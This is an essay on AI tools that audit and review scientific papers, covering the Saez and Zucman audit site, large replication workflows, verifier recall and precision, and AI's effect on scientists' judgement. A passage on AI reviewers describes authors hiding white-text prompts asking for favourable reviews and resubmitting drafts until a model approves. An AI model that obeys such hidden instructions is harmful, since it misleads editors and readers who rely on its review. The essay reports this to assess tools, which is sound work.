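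*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that Zucman replied the next day that other researchers had scrutinised the work for years and that "our code and data are public". He called the post, and especially Cowen's promotion of it, a hit job. Kelkar is a colleague of both economists at Berkeley, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he doubts that peer review deserves the reverence Zucman shows it.

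The 2,035 findings are still allegations. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) noted that the site cites no independent review of the full set, and none seems to have appeared since.

### What the site counts as a problem

One of the serious findings concerns a July 2026 working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman. They estimate that a British wealth tax would raise £10.41 billion in 2026. Households worth more than £100 million would have to pay at least 2% of their wealth each year, and the income tax they already pay would count towards this minimum. The revenue therefore depends on how much income tax they pay now.

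According to the audit, Tippet and Zucman assume that these households pay 0.2% of their wealth in income tax, while a study they cite assumes 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. A household worth £200 million would owe an extra £3.6 million on the first assumption and £1.6 million on the second. Using the cited study's figures, the AI agents calculated total revenue of about £8.01 billion.

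Anyone can look up the cited study and redo this calculation. Tippet and Zucman may have had a good reason for choosing the lower rate. EconoTimes reports that the audit found no response from them on this point, and that the paper is, according to its cover, a discussion document that has not been peer reviewed.

Other entries do not establish a mistake. One is that a paper has Swedish data only from 2000 onwards, which is a limitation. Another is that Saez and Zucman treat shareholders as paying all of the corporate tax, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay part of it, an issue economists have argued about for decades. In a third, the agents report only that they could not rebuild a paper's numbers from the public files, which might be the agents' fault.

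Some entries are fair to the economists. The one on their method for measuring inequality in real time alleges that the method missed a rise in the top 1%'s share during the pandemic, but describes its figures on government aid as accurate. Still, a single total that combines arithmetic mistakes, missing data and disputed assumptions is a poor measure of how many errors there are.

### Nearly all the errors point the same way

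Of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 97% make the paper's claim look stronger than it should. The site's table lists 703 problems that overstate the claim and 19 that understate it. Together, these 722 problems are about a third of the total.

If the economists' errors were innocent slips, one might expect more of them to go the other way, but the imbalance could also come from the audit. The adjudicator graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. An error that hid part of a rise in inequality would hardly undermine the claim that inequality is rising, so the adjudicator might grade it as minor, and the 97% excludes minor problems. AI agents asked to find faults may also look harder for reasons to doubt a claim than for reasons to support it.

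A comparison group could help separate these explanations. The same agents, with the same instructions, could review papers by economists who oppose wealth taxes and a random selection of papers from the same journals. If 97% of the problems in those papers also overstated the claims, the figure would not distinguish Saez and Zucman from other economists. A stricter test would remove the authors' names and reverse a paper's data and conclusion, much as Zhang and Li reversed their biological data, to see whether the agents still found the same faults.

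Another of the site's headline figures, "69% of papers have at least one", is unclear. It comes directly after the number of serious problems, so it probably means that 69% have at least one of those. EconoTimes took it to mean a problem of any kind, but the first five entries list between 11 and 22 problems each, so it would be surprising if 31% of the papers had none. The site's author was unknown, so nobody could ask which meaning was intended.

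### Does it matter who ran the audit?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. expects a "replication revolution" now that checking published research is so cheap. But he insists replications must themselves be replicable. The site's author shared no data or code, and Kelkar quotes Pielke as saying this is "enough to ignore the exercise".

That seems too strict for individual findings. If an anonymous critic shows that a paper misquotes a tax rate, readers can check the source without knowing who the critic is. They can't check the totals that way, because the totals depend on how the agents graded hundreds of judgement calls. Checking them would require the instructions, the logs and the discarded problems. The instructions are especially important because a small change in wording might steer an agent towards the result its user wants.

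A named author could also say why these two economists were chosen and whether the agents had audited anyone else first. Kelkar links to an earlier version of the site, but readers have nobody to ask what changed.

The economists also had no formal right of reply, whereas a journal that publishes a critique will often invite a response. If Saez, Zucman and their co-authors spent one hour on each problem, answering all 2,035 would take about a year of full-time work, and the agents could produce another list in the meantime. Kelkar thinks easy checking could be very good for science when researchers use it to help one another, but he fears that when opponents use it, the result will be an endless stream of papers and replications that settle nothing.

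Researchers can use AI heavily and still take responsibility for the work. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had Claude carry out a study of 11,718 economics working papers under his direction, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. The share of papers thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards. Wallsten takes sole responsibility for any errors, as journals' authorship rules would require. He also warns that he found his most striking result only after looking at every research programme, and that it rests on just 28 papers from 2026.

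### An audit of five whole journals

A month before the Saez and Zucman audit, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) published a much larger one, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. They examined 4,452 replication packages, the sets of data and code that economics journals ask authors to publish. They took every available package since 2000 from five leading journals, so they could not single out authors they disliked.

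Schwartz and colleagues' AI workflow reruns the original calculations and compares the results with the published numbers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78% of the total. A discrepancy could be a misprint, the effect of a newer software version, or a serious coding mistake. They give no count of confirmed errors alongside this figure, and they write that the workflow does not aim to evaluate articles.

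The workflow also tests how much results depend on small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit, such as one person or firm, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A change this large may not matter if the original estimate is close to zero, because even a tiny difference is then a large percentage. For example, a fall from 0.01 to −0.01 is a 200% change, but there may be no detectable effect in either case.

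Much of the rest of the project is constructive. In 496 articles, the workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. In 923, it added an analysis consistent with the original article's aims and assumptions. This is close to the cooperative use Kelkar hopes for, since most economists would welcome faster code.

The project also has weaknesses. Schwartz and colleagues call the workflow open-source, but they had not released it when the paper came out, so at that point it failed Pielke's test too. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which the paper discloses. But readers know whom to question, and the researchers have promised to publish what others need to check their work.

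The 78% figure also helps interpret the Saez and Zucman audit. AI agents find something to flag in most articles from the most selective economics journals, so a long list of flags doesn't by itself show that the two economists are unusually careless. The two projects count different things, though, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### What people find when they do the checking

People have also checked economics papers by hand, and found fewer faults. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on a large collaboration that examined 110 articles in economics and political science. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, and about 25% of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor issues such as missing software. In a later version, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, 72% of the statistically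 significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction when researchers varied the analysis.

People found coding errors in a quarter of the studies, while AI flagged discrepancies in more than three-quarters of a different set, and it isn't clear why the rates differ so much. The AI workflow may find real mistakes that people miss, raise more false alarms, or count more minor discrepancies. Someone would have to check a sample of its flags by hand to find out.

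Failing to reproduce a result is also common and often has a mundane explanation. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams who tried to reproduce recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, mainly because it was hard to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and chosen their samples. An AI auditor that can't reproduce a paper's numbers from public files may have run into the same problem.

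Even a competent reanalysis can give a different answer without showing that the original was wrong. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner describes an experiment in which 146 research teams estimated the same causal effect. Their estimates centred on similar values but varied considerably. Giving every team the same research design made their estimates agree less, partly because some teams did not follow it correctly. Agreement improved once the organisers also restricted how the teams prepared the data. Differences between researchers were often about as large as the uncertainty from sampling, which is the only kind most papers report.

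This makes it easy for a critic with a cheap AI agent to cheat by trying hundreds of reasonable analyses and reporting the one that makes the original result disappear. The slides *Replication reflections* call this "negative fishing" and propose that critics justify a new analysis before running it. Critics could do so by showing that the new method would perform better than the old one even if the original authors' assumptions were true, or that their own assumptions are more plausible.

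*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) directly tested how well people and AI work together when checking whether social science findings can be reproduced, and its title states the result. The manuscript dates from March 2026, before the models used in the autumn audits came out, so AI-led teams might do better now.

### How many flags survive an expert?

In November 2026 a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The accompanying website described an index of about 150,000 papers and an audit of 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the agents checked most of the 50,000 only for things like plagiarism and chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from detailed checks of 659 papers.

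Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at some of the claims. The first was about whether a simulation of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he did not count it as an error. He had more reason than most to accept the criticism, because he co-authored one of the papers the website cited against the claim. The AI's proposed correction also gave too much weight to a measurement method that astrophysicists generally avoid using alone.

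Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors are the AI's own mistakes and that people have had to spend time correcting them. But Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 claims, about papers he already knew, so his verdicts don't show what share of the total is wrong.

The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got much better results when he used AI over several months to check a few dozen papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five papers, and all five were real. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), he describes one in a paper he had co-written, where the proof of a theorem misdescribed some of the functions. His co-author had noticed the same mistake months earlier. The theorem still seems to be true, but in some of the other papers the AI found counterexamples to theorems as stated.

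| Audit | Who answers for it | What the AI checked | What it flagged | What is known about the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman site | Nobody named | 138 papers | 2,035 problems | No independent check of the whole list |
| Astrophysics site | The person who posted it | 659 papers in detail | 872 "major errors" | An expert rejected the first one |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Three named researchers | 4,452 replication packages | Discrepancies in 3,460 articles or appendices | No count of confirmed errors with the headline figure |
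| Castillo-Ramirez | Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen papers | Mistakes in five papers | All five real, by his own check |

Errors that an AI reports are easier to confirm in mathematics, where a reader can often do so in minutes. If the AI shows why a lemma fails for n = 2, there is little room for dispute. Castillo-Ramirez also chose papers he was able to judge. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, and he warns that a paper may still be wrong even if the AI finds no mistakes in it.

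The owners of the larger lists could estimate how many of their findings are sound by having independent experts check a random sample. This would take fairly little work and be more useful than adding many more unchecked findings. Suppose independent economists checked a random 30 of the 147 serious allegations against Saez and Zucman and upheld 24. Readers could then expect about 65% to 90% of the 147 to be sound.

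### A verifier that finds 99% of planted errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies. Reviewing them all by hand would have cost too much, so they needed an automated checker, or "verifier". In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they wrote a codebook that classifies the errors such a paper could contain, then measured how many known errors each verifier could detect.

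Recall is the share of the errors in a test that a verifier finds. The best models had a recall of about 30% in early 2025, about 83% by February 2026, and 99% in July, with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% comes from a test in which each paper contained one planted error. A researcher building such a test needs to know the right answer in advance. For example, she could take a paper whose code gives an effect of 15 percentage points and change the number in the text to 25. The verifier succeeds if it reports the mismatch.

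Errors that authors make themselves can be harder to find than errors inserted into a finished paper. An inserted error may contradict another part of the paper. But if an economist misreads a tax rate at the start of a project, every later calculation will be consistent with the mistake, and only someone who checks the original source will notice. The authors and usually the referees have also already missed the errors that remain in a published paper. And experts disagree about whether many of these, such as a doubtful assumption about who pays corporate tax, are errors at all.

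Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. This matters in practice because the audit of Saez and Zucman reported about 15 problems per paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the verifiers' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a human could safely skip the check.

A verifier with high recall can also raise many false alarms. One that flagged every sentence would find every error. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a serious error, and a verifier detects 99 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the 900 sound papers. It would flag 189 papers, and only 52% of those would have an error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess the precision of an older configuration, but there is no such figure for the one that reached a record 99% recall.

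Checking that a paper matches its own data and code can't catch every fault. In *Trust in data*, Bishop (2026) points out that an analysis can reproduce perfectly and still be worthless if the data are flawed or the method does not suit the question. One of her examples is a study that estimated the age of scientific ideas from when the words for them first appeared in print. A verifier can rerun the code to confirm that the researchers counted the words correctly, but this won't show whether words are a good measure of ideas.

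Readers may forget what each tool measures. The philosopher Carole Lee calls one version of this mistake "inference by false ascent", in which people take a sign of quality out of its original context and use it for something it doesn't support. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, thinks AI tools for evaluating science are especially prone to this, partly because people disagree about what the tools are for. Readers could easily treat a count of discrepancies as a ranking of economists by honesty, or take "99% recall on planted errors" to mean "99% accurate".

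### Human referees are a low bar

AI systems can also review papers before publication. Knowing how consistent human reviewers are helps us judge whether these systems are good enough. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees without telling the reviewers which papers they were. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%.

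Disagreement about a quarter of submissions is substantial when most submissions are rejected. Suppose each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 26. Then only the first committee accepts 13 papers, only the second accepts another 13, and both accept 10, so each committee rejects more than half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees that each chose 23 papers at random would disagree about 35, so the human committees did better than chance.

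Agreement with a human committee is a weak test of an AI reviewer. A program that rejected every paper would agree with such a committee 77% of the time, slightly more often than the two human committees agreed with each other. A better test would be whether the AI can pick out papers with known faults, or those that later prove important.

Consistent reviews can also keep a good paper from being published. When human referees make different mistakes, one journal may accept a good paper that another rejected. If the paper has an even chance at each of three journals, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 87.5%. If all three rely on the same AI model and it underrates the paper, all three are likely to reject it. Using models from different companies might not help much, given how similar their ideas were in Bisht and colleagues' tests.

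AI reviewers are also easy to fool, according to the Science News report *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026). Authors can hide a message to the AI in a manuscript, for instance in white text that a person would not see. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 preprints. Developers can filter out such messages, but a subtler method is to keep revising a draft and resubmitting it to the model until the model approves. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of approval on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts. Human referees are harder to exploit in this way because an author cannot consult the same one 20 times in quick succession.

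An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript would miss invented data, as human reviewers do. Nihar Shah's proposal that journals inspect the logs and code would help, and an AI system could do much of the reading.

### Slower, worse and more expensive?

In a *Science* editorial published on 16 July 2026, "AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive", editor-in-chief Holden Thorp argues that AI has increased the number of submissions and the number of errors in them, including invented references. Software can detect some of these problems, but each automated report creates more work for people, who must interpret it, contact the authors and decide what to do.

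Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of the editorial and a ten-point reply by Zhao Bin of Fudan University. Zhao accepts that made-up references and extra checking are real problems, but thinks they are temporary. He blames the pressure to publish, which produced bad papers long before AI did, and notes that top journals were already slow and expensive. He points out that the editorial gives no figures on how many faulty papers AI has caused or how much of editors' time it has saved.

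Zhao's request for figures is reasonable, although he doesn't offer any either. He is also right to question one of Thorp's stronger claims. Thorp argues that errors will persist for as long as researchers use language models, because the models work by probability and not by logic. But such models have produced proofs that a computer then checked step by step, so an unreliable model can still be part of a reliable process.

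Zhao's criticism of detection tools is weaker. He objects that software cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote a text, and notes that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. But Thorp was mainly discussing tools that look for false references, plagiarism and altered images. An editor can confirm that a reference doesn't exist without knowing whether AI wrote the text.

Thorp's point about the work that each report creates also applies to audits of published research. Pielke is right that finding possible errors has become very easy, but deciding whether they are real still takes a lot of work, at least outside mathematics. If an economist needed four hours to assess each of the 3,460 articles that Schwartz and colleagues' workflow flagged, the job would take nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

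To put that work to use, Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals could offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and referees could examine any specific objections from it. For papers already in print, he would like a public record attached to each one, showing which mistakes people have reported, whether anyone has confirmed them and whether the authors have fixed them. Such a record would list the claim about the British wealth tax as unconfirmed until someone had looked up the tax rate and Tippet and Zucman had had a chance to reply.

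## What happens to scientists' own judgement when they rely on AI?

Deferring to an AI system is safe only while experts can still tell when it is wrong. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey, for example, could reject an AI agent's criticism of a galaxy simulation because he knew the field. Lange requires that users have some way to notice a system's errors, but a scientist who has stopped exercising her own judgement may no longer notice them.

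Suppose an AI system analyses 1,000 datasets and gets 50 wrong. If the scientist checking its work catches 30 of the mistakes, 20 are published. If years of relying on the system have weakened her judgement and she catches only 10, 40 are published. If a better system made only 20 mistakes and she still caught only a fifth of them, 16 would be published, fewer than before her judgement weakened. So published work could become more accurate while scientists get worse at checking it, as long as AI improves fast enough. But if the system were then given a kind of data it handled badly, she would be slow to notice.

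### Three illusions of understanding

Much of the current debate goes back to an article in *Nature* by an anthropologist and a psychologist. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. It could read the literature and suggest hypotheses, stand in for data that are hard to collect (such as answers from human participants), analyse datasets too large for people, and judge other scientists' papers. In each role AI promises more work with less bias, which tempts scientists to treat it as a trusted colleague. They then become prone to three illusions:

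- The illusion of explanatory depth: scientists think they understand something better than they do. For example, a model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy, and its user concludes that she knows why the phenomenon happens.
- The illusion of exploratory breadth: scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
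- The illusion of objectivity: scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

The heart-failure laboratory could fall for the second illusion by screening the thousands of blood proteins it has data on and never asking whether something it hasn't measured matters more. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. They also note that before the AI boom, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour because questionnaires are easy to run online.

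The experiments Messeri and Crockett cite on illusions of understanding mostly tested people who were not scientists. In one, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. In another, students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. Working scientists might do better, and Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise in a field protects against illusions about it. They see little risk in scientists using AI to write code they could have written themselves. The risk is greater outside a scientist's own field, where people tend to trust AI more and are less able to spot its mistakes.

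Messeri and Crockett argue that better models will not remove these risks, and might increase them by attracting more uncritical trust. This is convincing for explanatory depth, since more accurate predictions make it more tempting to think one has an explanation. It is less convincing for exploratory breadth, because a more capable system might be able to test hypotheses that today's systems can't. Researchers can try to measure whether AI narrows science.

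### What 41 million papers show

The largest attempt so far is by Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, they trained a language model to recognise them from titles and abstracts. Its labels matched those of human experts well, with an F1 score of 0.875. (This score combines how many of the flagged papers really used AI with how many of the AI papers the model found, and 1 is perfect.)

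The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and the neural networks used for image recognition. Large language models appear only in the last few years of data. So "AI" in this study mostly means a tool that scientists apply to their own data, and the results are weak evidence of what AI scientists will do. The model also misses any use of AI that isn't evident from a paper's title and abstract.

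Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

These figures don't prove that AI caused the success. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, or have more money for them. They may also be counted as AI users more often simply because they write more papers. If 1% of papers use AI and a scientist counts as a user after one such paper, someone who writes 2 papers has a 2% chance of becoming a user, and someone who writes 20 has an 18% chance, even if AI helps neither of them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that selection explains all of it, but they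 acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

To measure the range of topics, they used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a random batch of papers, they found the central point c and took the distance to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers.

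Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but they compared two sets of papers, which doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it used to. AI papers are under 1% of the total, so the rest could be as varied as ever. Some of the difference may also come from wording, since the software will score abstracts that all mention neural networks as more alike even when their subjects differ.

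The other well-known figure is a 22% drop in "engagement", meaning that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as scientists concentrating on popular results without building on each other's work. But they also found that the papers citing a given AI paper span a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper. This suggests a more innocent explanation for part of the drop, since a geologist and a cancer researcher who borrow the same method have little reason to cite each other.

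### Can AI lead scientists to neglected questions?

Hao and colleagues examined possible reasons why AI papers cluster in certain areas, and found that the availability of data mattered most. If AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, a tool that supplies missing data might draw research into areas that had little. AlphaFold provides a good test. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, as scientists moved towards less-studied proteins.

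They also kept determining structures in the laboratory at almost the same rate, and they seem to have used the predictions to help with that work. But early-stage drug development had not yet extended to the proteins with newly predicted structures.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more broadly that AI widens the range of hypotheses science can explore. In cosmology, for example, an AI system could generate candidates from whole families of possible theories of gravity, compare them with data and propose experiments to tell them apart, on a scale no person could match. This is plausible when a computer can work out what each candidate predicts. But generating more candidates doesn't guarantee more variety. In Bisht and colleagues' tests, 12 leading models produced similar hypotheses.

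### More papers at a management journal

A journal's records show what authors thought was good enough to submit, including papers that editors and reviewers later rejected. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, examined 6,957 first submissions received since January 2021. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *More Versus Better* that submissions rose by 42%, with AI-assisted writing accounting for nearly all the growth. The earlier of the two periods they compared runs to November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so the 42% doesn't cleanly compare submissions before and after the release.

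They used a commercial detector, Pangram, to score how much of each abstract seemed to come from AI. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, a high score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout. The detector cannot tell whether authors used AI for their analysis or background research. For submissions after ChatGPT's release, the outcomes were:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
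|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers that used AI heavily did badly with editors, while light use did no visible harm. The editors probably didn't know which papers AI had written, so they seem to have reacted to quality. The heavy-use papers also scored as harder to read on a standard formula, though such formulas measure word and sentence length, not the thought behind them.

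When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant, so AI may not make people write worse papers. Authors whose papers would have been rejected anyway may use AI more. Incentives also seem to matter. Some business schools had sharply increased their output after a 2005 ranking that counted publications in selected journals. After ChatGPT's release, submissions with substantial AI writing rose more at those schools than at similar ones that had not responded to the ranking. Some authors may submit papers they know are weak because their employer counts papers.

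Reviewers use AI too. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement. AI-written reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human ones, with more about theory and less about data. Reviewers' use of AI threatens judgement more directly than a surge in weak papers does, because reviewers are supposed to catch what authors miss. The editors say "the humans are getting tired", though so far they have kept most of the weak papers out.

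### More hypotheses than anyone can test

In the natural sciences, the pressure falls on laboratory work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, draws on records of 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. In the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage over the past two years, such as experiments or data collection.

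Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise says that AI agents make ideas easy to generate, but testing them is still slow and expensive in most fields, so the gap between generating and testing ideas is widening. Automated laboratories suit only some kinds of work, and cells take as long to grow as before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) agrees that experiments remain a constraint, and says scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis unless they have a good reason to expect a result.

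Someone therefore has to choose among the explanations an AI system proposes. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. When he described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, it returned five explanations within two days, and the first was the one his team had reached but not published. Penadés recognised it at once because of those years of work. A team new to the problem would still have needed experiments to choose among the five plausible explanations.

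In another of Google DeepMind's examples, the AI chose better than the expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of his worked in tests on human liver cells, but two of the AI's did. Five drugs are too few to show which generally chooses better, and the company chose which examples to publicise. Still, a laboratory with a long list of candidates might reasonably let an AI system rank them.

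But a laboratory usually tests only the candidates ranked highest. Suppose the heart-failure team's system lists 40 proteins instead of four, and the team tests the first two. If the system consistently ranks one kind of protein too low, no experiment will reveal the error, and the system's record on the proteins the team does test could look excellent. The team could guard against this by occasionally testing a randomly chosen protein from lower down the list. That would take scarce laboratory time, but without it the team can't learn what the system misses.

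### Where the saved time goes

The optimistic reply to Messeri and Crockett is that AI takes over routine work, leaving scientists more time to check results and ask new questions. Some evidence supports this. The scientists in the survey said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

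Many scientists do check what AI gives them, but the survey doesn't show how many mistakes they find, and an hour of checking is more useful when the checker knows the method. The scientists also estimated their own savings. Hall notes that the participants came from online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent users of AI. Google also sells the kind of tool it was studying.

Study participants gave mixed answers about whether AI leads scientists to new questions. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports from an interview with Codreanu that most participants saw greater ambition and broader research agendas, but about half said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both could be true, since a biologist may learn about a promising method from physics and still choose the project that AI can help her finish by spring. Codreanu also told Gamble that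 the study had not examined the quality of the untested hypotheses. He suspects that many are worth considering, but a longer list of poor ideas would be a drawback.

OpenAI has data on what scientists do as well as what they report. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, a check or a revision. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which is where checking should matter most. The share of answers they checked could be higher or lower than a third, because some follow-ups only ask for a change of wording, and scientists can check an answer without telling ChatGPT.

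Liao and colleagues also found that scientists exploring new directions often asked AI to suggest what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They were therefore most open to AI's suggestions when choosing a direction, which is when the similarity between different models' ideas could narrow research the most.

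### How do new scientists learn to judge?

Penadés and Peltz developed their judgement before AI agents existed. Google DeepMind warns that agents could "de-skill new generations of scientists" before they have the judgement to use the tools well. It suggests that graduate training may need periods without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Google DeepMind builds agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate this danger, but it offers no measurement of it here.

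Training in AI tools is also lagging behind their use. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that wrote AI papers had 31% fewer junior scientists than other teams (an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89), but only 11% fewer established scientists. This could be an early sign of a problem, because if AI does the work on which junior scientists used to learn, fewer of them will get the practice. But computational projects may always have needed fewer people. The junior scientists who did use AI were also more likely to go on to lead a project, though that doesn't show whether they can spot a faulty analysis.

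An experiment could measure a loss of skill, which surveys and publication records can't. Researchers would assign trainees at random to work with or without AI for several months, then ask all of them to find the faults in the same analysis without help. Over-reliance needs a different test. Researchers would give trainees an AI system that is sometimes wrong and count how often they accept a wrong answer to a question they could have got right alone. The two problems can occur separately. A skilled scientist in a hurry may accept an answer she could have corrected, and a scientist who has lost a skill may know it and ask a colleague to check.

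A laboratory can collect some of this evidence as it works. Before the heart-failure team looked at the system's nomination, each member could write down which protein they would choose and why. The team would compare these choices with the system's once the experiments were done. This would take a few minutes per project and give trainees a reason to form their own opinion. After enough projects, the team would know how often its members had been right when the system was wrong.
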